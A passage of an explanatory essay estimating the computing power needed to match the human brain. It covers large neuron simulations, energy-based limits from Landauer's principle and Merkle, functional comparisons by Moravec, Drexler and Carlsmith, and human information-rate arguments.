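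Simpler neurons make a much larger simulation possible. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each neuron adds up its inputs, loses some of the total over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The program ran on 18,432 nodes at a sustained 24.44 petaflops. That is only about three times the rate of the mouse simulation, for nearly 10,000 times as many neurons. We can't conclude that 24 petaflops is enough to run a brain in real time, because the same machine could simulate a brain that needs far more computation per second if it had long enough.

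This model is also not a working human brain. Feng and colleagues assigned the connections at random, following the overall pattern in brain scans, and kept their strengths fixed, so the model cannot learn by changing them. They used it to compare firing patterns in a resting brain with and without epilepsy. The run shows that a computer can simulate this many simple neurons, but not whether simple neurons are good enough for thinking.

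### Slow chemistry inside the cell

Dettmers called his figure an underestimate because it left out most of the chemistry inside neurons. Byrnes quotes him citing findings that neurons can learn without firing, through proteins, and that they change their own genome to produce the proteins a task requires. He thought mechanisms like these raised the brain's computing power by many powers of ten.

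The usual answer is that such processes are slow. Carlsmith gives the example of neuropeptides, signaling molecules that drift through the space between cells. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of them. Nearly all neuropeptides act through receptors whose effects begin slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. A program could update such a slow process once a second instead of a thousand times.

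However, the total compute also depends on how many slow processes there are, as the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone pointed out to Carlsmith. Suppose that each of 10^11 neurons has 1,000 chemical quantities that matter, and that updating each one takes 10 FLOP once a second. These updates add one petaflop. If each of 10^14 synapses has 1,000 such quantities, their updates add 1,000 petaflops. The argument that slow processes need little compute is therefore convincing for chemicals that affect a whole cell or a group of cells, but much less so if every synapse has its own complicated chemistry.

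### Simulating a mechanism and doing its job

Byrnes's main reply to all these high estimates is that simulating a mechanism can take far more computation than doing the same job directly. In his example, a computer could multiply two numbers by simulating a pocket calculator's chip transistor by transistor, or it could simply multiply them.

He also cites emulators for the Super Nintendo, a game console from the early 1990s. Good-enough emulators could run the games on a 25 MHz computer, but a perfect emulator needed a 3 GHz one. That is 120 times the clock speed, and the difference in computing power is even larger because newer processors also do more per cycle. Players hardly noticed most of the details that the extra computing reproduced.

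Some parts of the brain might be replaced with as little computation. Byrnes mentions the complicated circuits that neurons form to produce regular rhythms, which have puzzled neuroscientists for generations. A programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code that uses a sine function. Carlsmith describes a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces the rhythms for moving the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives. When researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified model of this circuit, they found that very different settings of the neurons and synapses could produce nearly the same rhythm, so that task doesn't require copying one animal's exact settings. But a sine function alone would leave out part of what the circuit does. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its chemistry also helps it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, and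 that most models can't reproduce this.

The weak point in Byrnes's reply is its assumption that somebody can work out the brain's algorithm and write it in a form that suits a computer, or that training can produce an equivalent program. The people who wrote Super Nintendo emulators knew which instructions the console carried out, but nobody has a comparable description of the cortex. Without one, it is hard to tell which details a program can leave out, so it is safer to simulate more of them.

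Byrnes argues that the brain's learning algorithm can't be too complicated. People can learn rocket engineering, although nothing like it existed when the brain evolved, so the algorithm must rely on very general assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things consist of other things. He doubts that a method this general could depend on countless special mechanisms, though he admits that this is an intuition, not a rigorous argument. It is a fairly good reason to expect that a programmer could write the learning method down, but a weaker reason to expect the method to need little computing, because even a short program can need an enormous amount.

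### The limit from the brain's energy use

Physics gives a rough upper limit on the brain's computation without requiring an understanding of neurons. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information.

Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value, such as 0, whatever its value was before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At absolute temperature T, this means giving off at least kT ln 2 of heat. The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is

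1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

At this energy per bit, a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg calculated 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, but he used less than half the energy per bit that the formula gives. Carlsmith's assumption that all 20 watts go to computing is generous. By loose estimates, about 40% of the brain's energy goes to other things, such as maintaining its cells.

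An ordinary FLOP also erases bits, because it turns two numbers into one. Unless the computer saves an input, each FLOP erases at least as many bits as one number contains. An ideal computer with the brain's temperature and power could therefore do at most about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or 2 × 10^21 with 4-bit numbers. If each operation erased only one bit, the limit would be 7 × 10^21.

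These figures limit what the brain can do only if its operations erase bits, and in principle they might not. A computation is reversible if its inputs can be worked out from its outputs, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for it. For example, adding two numbers becomes reversible if the computer keeps one of them along with the sum. A brain that worked this way could do far more than 7 × 10^21 operations per second on 20 watts. Any limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain therefore depends on assuming that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to replace it.

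Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted, thought something like this was probably true. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought it possible that some processes in the brain come close to being reversible. The known parts of the brain are far less efficient than that, though. A typical spike in the cortex gives off 10^10 to 10^11 kT. Even one molecule of ATP, which supplies energy in cells, releases about 25 kT, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least 10 of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would lower the limit to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

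If the assumption holds, intelligence can't require the metabolome level of 10^25 FLOP/s, which is more than 1,000 times the limit. If counted in 8-bit operations, the electrophysiology level and Beniaguev's network also exceed the limit, and Dettmers's estimate slightly exceeds it. This supports Byrnes's distinction between simulating a mechanism and doing its job, because simulating the brain would take more computation than the brain itself could have performed.

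The limit is much less informative about smaller numbers, since it would hold whether the brain needed 10^13 FLOP/s or 10^20. Carlsmith's figures for the V100, an older data-center GPU, show how far such a limit can be from the actual rate. The chip uses 300 watts and does about 10^14 FLOP/s, so it uses roughly a billion times the minimum energy per operation. Its power use and Landauer's principle alone imply that it does no more than 10^23 operations per second, which is correct but far too high to be useful as an estimate of its speed.

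### Merkle's lower limit

A limit comes closer to an estimate if it starts from the energy that neurons actually use. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, based his on the cost of sending a spike along an axon. Many axons have a fatty covering with gaps about a millimeter apart, and the spike jumps from one gap to the next. Each jump discharges a small stretch of membrane, which the cell then has to recharge. The membrane stores electrical energy as a capacitor does, so Merkle used the formula for a capacitor, with a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads and a voltage of 0.11 volts:

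½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump.

He allowed 10 watts for useful work, which gives at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. This is far below the limit from Landauer's principle, because each jump takes well over a million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

To convert jumps into operations at synapses, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. People can recognize an image in about 100 milliseconds, and crossing a synapse takes about one millisecond, so a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimeters, from the eye to the back of the brain and somewhat farther. That gives one synapse per millimeter, and therefore at most 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. From this and other estimates, he concluded that the brain does between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

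The conversion is the least reliable step. Merkle counted the synapses that a signal crosses one after another, but an axon has many branches, and a single spike can reach synapses on all of them, so the brain could perform many more synapse operations per millimeter that a spike travels. Each operation may also take more than one FLOP to reproduce. Merkle's limit is two petaflops at one FLOP per operation, but 200 petaflops at Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs.

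## Comparing programs with the parts of the brain that do the same task

Anyone who counts signals or simulates neurons has to decide which details of a neuron matter. A functional estimate avoids that decision by treating the brain as a black box. It starts with a program that does roughly the same job as some part of the brain. If the program needs C FLOP/s to work at human speed, and that part makes up a fraction f of the brain, then

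FLOP/s for the whole brain ≈ C ÷ f.

If a program needs 10^12 FLOP/s to do the work of 1% of the brain, the whole brain's work should take about 10^14 FLOP/s, or a tenth of a petaflop. Engineers can measure how much computing the program uses fairly well, but the fraction of the brain that does the same work is mostly a matter of judgment. The estimate also assumes that the rest of the brain's work needs as much computing, relative to its size, as the part in the comparison.

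### Moravec's retina calculation

The best-known functional estimate starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina because biologists understand it unusually well and roboticists had already written programs that do similar work. A human retina has about 100 million neurons but only about a million optic nerve fibers leading out of it. Each fiber signals differences in light that mark an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.

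Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

10^6 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina by his figures, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, that is a tenth of a petaflop. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

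Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec scaled by size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, whereas Anders Sandberg preferred to scale by the number of neurons. Carlsmith tried several ways of scaling and got results from 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s, so a petaflop is enough by all of these estimates if Moravec was right about the retina. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash didn't come, adjust to a huge range of brightness, and suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

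### Newer models of the retina

Neural networks that predict the retina's output need far more computation than Moravec's programs. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one on the responses of salamander retinas to natural scenes. Carlsmith estimates that a version covering 2,500 output cells would need about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^7 per cell. At that rate, the million output cells of a human retina would need about 10^13 FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure. In 2017, Batty and colleagues trained a network on primate cells that needs about 10^5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds. If each cell needs its own copy of the network, the whole retina would need about 10^14 FLOP/s.

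| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From Maheswaranathan's 10^13 | From Batty's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 times | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 times | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
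| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 times | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The newer models imply that matching a brain would take between ten and 100,000 one-petaflop machines. These estimates could be too low, because the researchers trained the models on a narrow set of small black-and-white images, and the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain.

Carlsmith still considers them only weak evidence for a higher requirement. He is very unsure how to scale networks like these to a whole retina, and their size depends partly on design choices that no one has shown to be necessary. As with Beniaguev's network, predicting the exact signals of particular cells may also be harder than doing their job. He notes that an image classifier can process ten much larger pictures a second with about 10^10 FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network needs. The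 classifier presumably does some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, as well as much that the retina doesn't do.

### Drexler's case for a petaflop

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most direct argument that a petaflop is enough in section 40 of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. His reference machine is a computer that NVIDIA introduced in 2017 for about $150,000. It runs at 960 trillion FLOP/s, which is nearly a petaflop. He asks what fraction of this machine a program uses to do a task at human speed, and what fraction of the brain's current activity the same task would take. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives the number of brains the machine is equivalent to.

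Drexler's speech example uses Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu that could match or exceed human accuracy in transcribing spoken English and Mandarin. It needs about 10^9 FLOP/s, a millionth of a petaflop, to keep up with one speaker. Drexler estimates that the brain regions for hearing and word meaning probably make up more than 1% of the brain. If transcription took a tenth of that 1%, it would use a thousandth of the brain. A whole brain devoted to the task could then transcribe a thousand speakers at once, while a petaflop machine could transcribe a million, so the machine would have the capacity of 1,000 brains.

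The image example uses Google's Inception, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as well as people do. Drexler assumes a rate of ten pictures a second and that the task takes 1% of the visual cortex, which makes up more than a tenth of the brain. For translation, he assumes that Google's system handles one sentence a second and that a human translator uses 1% of the brain's activity on vocabulary, grammar and idiom, not counting any broader understanding of the text.

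| Task | FLOP/s at human speed | Fraction of a petaflop | Assumed fraction of the brain | Brains per petaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing images | 10^10 | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 |
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 1,000 |
| Translating | 10^11 | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 100 |

The formula gives 10^12 FLOP/s for a whole brain in the speech example and 10^13 in the other two. Drexler concludes that a petaflop machine probably has at least the brain's basic capacity, and his best guess is that it has at least ten times as much. His result is near the bottom of the published estimates that AI Impacts (2015) lists, which run from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Ray Kurzweil did a similar calculation with a program for locating sounds. The program needed 10^11 calculations a second for a job that he assigned to 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

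Drexler's argument doesn't need an exact value for the brain fraction. A petaflop would be too little for a brain only if transcribing speech took less than a millionth of the brain's activity. If activity were spread evenly, a millionth of it would come from about 86,000 neurons, fewer than Moravec gives for a housefly. It seems unlikely that so few neurons could do what Deep Speech 2 does. Drexler adds that anyone who rejects his conclusion has to believe that every task on the list uses a similarly tiny fraction of the brain's activity.

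### What fraction of the brain does the program replace?

Drexler invites readers to choose their own fractions of the brain for each task, but he finds it hard to believe that the early visual processing done by networks like Inception would take less than a thousandth of the brain or more than a tenth. The visual cortex is about 20% of the brain, and much of it extracts features from images. Even if the fraction is a thousandth, a petaflop machine is equivalent to 100 brains.

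Carlsmith doubts that such limits mean much. The calculation works best if each part of the brain has its own job, and several neuroscientists told him this picture is outdated. In mice, the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, also responds to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. When Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in the same area of monkeys' brains, images explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons, and an average of about 28% in that half.

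He illustrates the difficulty by asking, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" It isn't clear that "at least a millionth" would be a cautious answer, or even a meaningful one. Similarly, if a classifier and the visual cortex do different kinds of work, assuming that the classifier does only a very small fraction of the cortex's work doesn't make the comparison safe.

Some evidence suggests that programs somewhat resemble the parts of the brain that do the same task. Early layers of image classifiers contain units that detect lines and edges at particular angles, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do. Cadena and colleagues used a network trained to classify images to predict the firing of monkey neurons, and it accounted for about half of the variation that the images could explain. Other researchers have used such networks to design images that make neurons in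 a later visual area fire more than natural images do.

Carlsmith uses the monkey results for a loose estimate of the overlap. If images explain 28% of the firing in half of the neurons, and the network accounts for half of that, its share is

½ × 28% × ½ = 7%

of the activity in the primary visual cortex. This makes Drexler's assumption of 1% of the visual cortex look reasonable. But predicting 7% of the variation in a region's activity is not the same as doing 7% of its work, because the predictable part could be the easy part.

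### How well does the program do the job?

If a program is much worse than a person at a task, comparing the two will underestimate the brain's power. Image classifiers match people on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, but Barbu and colleagues found that the classifiers' performance fell by 40% to 45% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to avoid the usual biases of such tests. Tiny changes to a picture can also make a program mistake a school bus for an ostrich. People may be able to recognize as many as 30,000 kinds of objects, and they know about 5,000 faces on average.

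Carlsmith therefore adjusts for quality as well as for the fraction of the brain. Like Drexler, he starts with a classifier that needs 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second. He multiplies this by 10, 100 or 1,000 to allow for what a fully human-level system might need. The factor of 10 roughly covers the greater detail in the signals from a human eye. The factor of 100 roughly matches the extra computing used by a larger network that does better on photographs like those in ObjectNet. He admits he took the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air".

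| Estimate | Share of visual cortex used | Share of the brain's neurons | Extra computing for human quality | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith's middle estimate is one to ten petaflops, at least 100 times Drexler's figure for vision. Both start with the same 10^10 FLOP/s. Most of the difference comes from the allowance for matching human quality. The rest comes from the fraction of the brain assigned to vision, because Carlsmith counts neurons, and the visual cortex has a smaller share of the brain's neurons than of its volume.

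He calls these inputs "very made-up" and gives functional estimates less weight than his count of neural signals. But he takes the vision estimates as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't far too low. They would be well above that range only if a model doing the work of just 1% of the primary visual cortex needed about 1,000 times as much computing as his classifier.

The comparison also depends on the task chosen. An efficient program that locates every object in a picture uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per picture, 300 times as much as the classifier, which only names the main object. Locating objects seems closer to what people use their eyes for.

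### The computing that a self-driving car needs

An engineer on a self-driving car team raised a similar objection in an online discussion of brain estimates. He wrote that recognizing objects from a few full-resolution cameras took 300 to 400 trillion operations a second, about the full capacity of one of the best accelerator boards of the time. He called the result an inferior version of the human visual cortex because it lacked generality and still made mistakes that could cause a crash. His figure is equal to 0.3 to 0.4 petaflops for vision alone, which is 30,000 to 40,000 times what Drexler's image classifier needs.

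It would be wrong to divide this figure by Drexler's fraction of a thousandth, which would give 300 to 400 petaflops for a brain. A system that watches traffic through several cameras does far more than name the object in a small picture, so it should count as a larger share of the brain. If the system did everything the visual cortex does, and the visual cortex is 20% of the brain, the whole brain would need 1.5 to 2 petaflops. The engineer's description implies a higher figure, because his system was not as good as human vision.

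However, a car's cameras record fine detail across the whole picture, while people see sharply only near the center of their gaze. The engineer also gave a round figure with no breakdown, and a carmaker has reason to use all the computing power on a board it has already paid for. His example is good evidence that Drexler's image classifier is too limited to represent human vision, but it doesn't show that the brain's computing power is far above a petaflop.

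Moravec also mentions Navlab, an experimental vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University that could follow roads on long trips in the 1990s with about 100 million instructions a second. The engineer's system used at least three million times as much computing. Both programs helped to steer a vehicle, so we can infer very little from a task's name about how much computing is needed to do the task to a given standard.

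### From narrow skills to general reasoning

Even perfect figures for vision, speech and translation would not establish whether the rest of the brain's work takes equally little computing. Moravec had some reason to scale from one part to the whole. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, so he thought the brain must consist largely of regular structures shaped by learning. He also argued that the retina may do more computing for its size than average brain tissue, because vision is important to survival. Drexler agrees that typical brain tissue is probably less active than a working retina, which would make Moravec's estimate too high.

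However, all of Drexler's examples are tasks that programs could already do well by 2019. Researchers developed those programs on the hardware they had, so the list is biased toward tasks that need little computing. If planning an experiment took 10^18 FLOP/s, Drexler would have had no working program to put in the table. Adding more successful programs would not remove this bias. The programs in his table also don't learn while they work, and he leaves the brain's formation of long-term memories out of the comparison, so his figures don't include the computing needed for such learning.

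Drexler's view of general intelligence makes it easier to estimate its computing needs from those of narrow programs. He expects general intelligence to consist of many specialized services that call on one another, together with the ability to develop new ones. On that view, running it takes as much computing power as the services active at the moment, and existing narrow programs are a fair sample of those services. They are a much poorer guide if general reasoning depends on some process that none of them contains.

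### Chess and science

Paul Christiano has observed that a computer can play superhuman chess with less computing power than an insect's brain has. Whether this is exactly right depends on which estimate of the insect's computing power one uses. Moravec estimated a housefly's brain at 10^8 instructions a second, while scaling Carlsmith's range down to its 100,000 neurons gives 10^7 to 10^11 FLOP/s. As for the chess, Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, compared with 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, so Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against it.

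The functional formula gives an absurdly low answer for chess. If a program needs 10^10 FLOP/s and a grandmaster uses a tenth of the brain to play, the whole brain comes out at 10^11 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The formula fails because people are so inefficient at chess. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two long numbers in one's head similarly takes a lot of brain activity to do the work of a single FLOP. He considers recognizing objects a better test, because evolution shaped the brain to spot predators and food.

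Moravec nonetheless used chess to support his retina estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions a second. This is about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction. If a later program beat Kasparov with a thousandth of Deep Blue's computing, Moravec could keep his estimate for the brain by changing the thirtieth to a thirty-thousandth, so the comparison is very little evidence for the estimate.

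Christiano's example is more useful as a warning against judging a task by how hard people find it. Since evolution has had little time to adapt the brain to science, it may be possible to do science with much less computing than a scientist's brain performs. But chess has a few exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can simulate millions of moves. A scientist has to choose which question to ask, draw on knowledge from many fields, and often wait months to find out whether an idea was right. Large language models come closest to doing this, and they need far more computing than a chess program.

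## Estimates from human input and output rates

A functional estimate needs a working program and a guess about how much of the brain does the same job. A simpler method ignores what happens inside the brain. It takes the rate at which information enters or leaves a person and multiplies it by the number of operations a computer would need for each unit of information:

FLOP/s ≈ bits per second × FLOP per bit.

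One way to estimate the computation a person performs is to multiply the bits they take in or put out each second by the operations needed per bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Moravec's retina calculation, which uses 100 instructions per image point, has roughly this form. A whole person takes in about 10^9 bits per second through the senses and puts out about 10 bits per second as behavior. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the operations needed per bit for a whole person, and we can infer very little about that number from the bit rates.

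### How fast people take in and use information

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people act on about 10 bits of information per second in almost any task. According to Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they gathered their figures from published studies, popular science articles and Guinness World Records instead of running new experiments.

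Their method is to ask what a person might do in the next second and how likely each possibility is. If action i has probability p_i, the uncertainty in bits, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

According to an estimate given to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, a typist can produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in a second. If all the strings are equally likely, each carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

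The task determines which actions count as different. Holding a key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 produces the same text, so Zheng and Meister ignore the difference. They also subtract any uncertainty about the person's actions that would remain even if we knew the task and everything the person had done so far. This uncertainty is zero for a typist who makes no mistakes.

A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A letter picked at random from the alphabet would carry 4.7 bits, but typists copy random letters much more slowly.

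To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister looked at people who study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or 2^65, so memorizing one means taking in 65 bits. A record holder memorized one in about 5.5 seconds.

| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
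| Pressing the key that matches a light | up to 10 lights | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | bursts of about 20 seconds | 10 to 12 |
| Memorizing a scrambled cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28 to 45 |
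| Speaking | recordings in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing drawings | usually two of 1,000 objects in half a second | 40 |

The results vary by almost a factor of ten, partly because researchers count in different ways. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds but about 13 at the level of words. Some of Zheng and Meister's arithmetic is also rough. For Tetris, they assume 36 ways to place a piece and three to four pieces a second, which works out to 16 to 21 bits per second, but they report 7. These differences are very small compared with the gap between the information rates of behavior and the senses.

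For the senses, they start with the cones, the light-sensitive cells that do most of the work in everyday vision. A cone's voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts and random noise of about 1 millivolt, and it can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives

20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second.

The roughly 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second. The retina then compresses the signal. The million fibers of the optic nerve can carry at most about 10^8 bits per second if each one fires 50 times a second and each spike carries 2 bits. The eye reaches these capacities only when the light is good and the scene changes quickly, and someone looking at a blank wall receives far less information.

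### Posture, balance and other unconscious control

Several neuroscientists accept the estimate for deliberate tasks. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Scientific American that the work seems to reveal an upper limit at "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation". Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight" in The New York Times (2024). But he objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate".

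Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high data rates, has calculated how much information posture contains. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows ten positions for each, and records them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

This is the amount of data needed to record each joint separately. A person has to choose less than that, because joints tend to move together and posture a tenth of a second from now is mostly predictable from posture now. English text is compressible for the same kind of reason. But ten positions per joint is very coarse, so the calculation may also leave out a good deal of the control people have over their movements.

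Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how a person can make only a few choices per second while doing something much more complicated. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn next, but must also position the fingers, keep a grip on the cube, coordinate many muscles and correct the movement by touch. Zheng and Meister's measure counts only the decision. Meister accepts that the brain might process much more information unconsciously, but he told Neith that he has seen no evidence that this lets anyone learn or respond much faster than expected.

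Whether the missing signals matter depends on what the AGI has to do. Most of Carlsmith's examples, such as writing code and reviewing a paper, need only text input and output, so tens of bits per second is the right scale for them. A walking robot also has to control its balance, but even thousands of bits per second would be tiny compared with the capacity of the cones, and we can't tell from either rate how much calculation balancing requires.

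### The missing number of operations per bit

A petaflop machine could perform about 10^6 FLOP for each bit of human sensory input, or about 10^14 FLOP for each bit of behavioral output.

| Flow of information | Bits per second | FLOP available per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^5 |
| Optic nerve | up to 10^8 | at least 10^7 |
| Coarse body posture | 465 | 2 × 10^12 |
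| Speech sounds | 39 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Deliberate behavior | 10 | 10^14 |

These allowances seem generous, but we can't tell whether they are enough without knowing how much computation each bit requires. One could try to estimate this from an existing program, such as the image classifier ResNet-152, which uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture. Zheng and Meister describe a similar classifier, AlexNet, as extracting 10 bits, enough to choose one of 1,000 categories, from an image of 1.2 million bits. If ResNet-152's input and output are the same sizes, it uses about 8,000 FLOP per bit of input and 10^9 FLOP per bit of output.

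At 8,000 FLOP per bit of input, the 10^9 bits per second from a person's senses would require 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At 10^9 FLOP per bit of output, the 10 bits per second of human behavior would require 10^10 FLOP/s. The first estimate is 800 times the second, even though both are based on the same program doing the same task. Both are far below a petaflop, but nobody has a program for general reasoning at human level from which to measure the right number of FLOP per bit.

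Even a single program may have no fixed amount of computation per bit of input and output. A chess program can analyze the same position for a second or for an hour. The position and the move take the same number of bits to write down either way, but the program does 3,600 times as much computation in the hour.

Human thinking varies in the same way, because the brain keeps working when someone thinks quietly and produces almost no output. A mathematician might spend a year proving a theorem and write a proof of 100,000 characters, or about 100,000 bits. A petaflop machine running for a year does about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3 × 10^17 FLOP per bit of the proof. That is 3,000 times the figure in the table, which assumes that a person produces 10 bits every second.

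If people act on only 10 bits per second, thinking might not need much computation. Some of Zheng and Meister's examples seem to support this. A model circuit of just 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of how monkeys make simple decisions. AlexNet has 650,000 artificial neurons, which Zheng and Meister compare with a few square millimeters of cortex. A fruit fly can fly, find food and court a mate with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 flies.

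Zheng and Meister don't know why the brain has so many neurons for such a slow stream of decisions. They doubt that it uses the extra neurons to average out noise, since a single neuron can transmit several bits per spike. They also doubt that the extra neurons are spare copies, because a small stroke in the visual cortex, for example, can destroy sight in part of the visual field. They speculate that people may need billions of neurons to switch quickly between thousands of small tasks a day, each with its own sensory inputs and movements.

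Frederick Eberhardt, a philosopher at Caltech, suggested to Neith that the brain may need a great deal of redundancy for the right connections to develop. If he is right, a finished AGI might work with far fewer parts than a brain has. If the extra neurons instead do the switching, and switching is hard, an AGI might need to reproduce much of their work. A person would act on about 10 bits per second in either case, so measuring that rate can't help us choose between the two explanations.

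### Catching a ball with a 286

Other people have used input rates to argue that a computer is too small for general intelligence. Yudkowsky, in a remark that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, said a superintelligence could "probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286" (an Intel processor from 1982), perhaps with less fine motor control. He was describing the best program that could exist and didn't suggest that people could write it soon. Byrnes knew of no written justification for the claim.

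The 286 is about a billion times slower than a petaflop machine. A fast version ran at 12.5 million cycles a second. It took 7 cycles to add two whole numbers and 13 to multiply them, so it could do roughly a million such operations per second. Floating-point arithmetic required a second chip and took 100 to 200 cycles per operation.

A critic in an online discussion argued that this is too slow even to catch a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away. The critic assumed that a computer could predict the ball's path from three images taken close together, a simplification that favors the 286. Each image is 320 by 240 pixels, or 76,800 pixels, with one byte for the brightness of each pixel.

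The computer first has to read the images. The 286 reads two bytes at a time, and each read takes four cycles of 80 nanoseconds, or 320 nanoseconds. An image therefore takes about 12 milliseconds to read. (The critic mistakenly used 220 nanoseconds and got 8.5 milliseconds, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

Then it has to find the ball. The critic assumed that this takes at least one pass with a small filter, a common step in image processing. For every pixel, the program multiplies the pixel and its eight neighbors by fixed weights and adds up the results. The critic counted nine multiplications and nine additions:

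9 × 13 + 9 × 7 = 180 cycles, or 14.4 microseconds per pixel.

For 76,800 pixels this comes to 1.1 seconds per image, or 3.3 seconds for all three. A ball thrown gently, at 5 meters a second, covers 15 feet in about 0.9 seconds. The critic thought even this calculation was generous, because finding a ball normally takes more than one simple filter and the processor would also need time to move numbers around.

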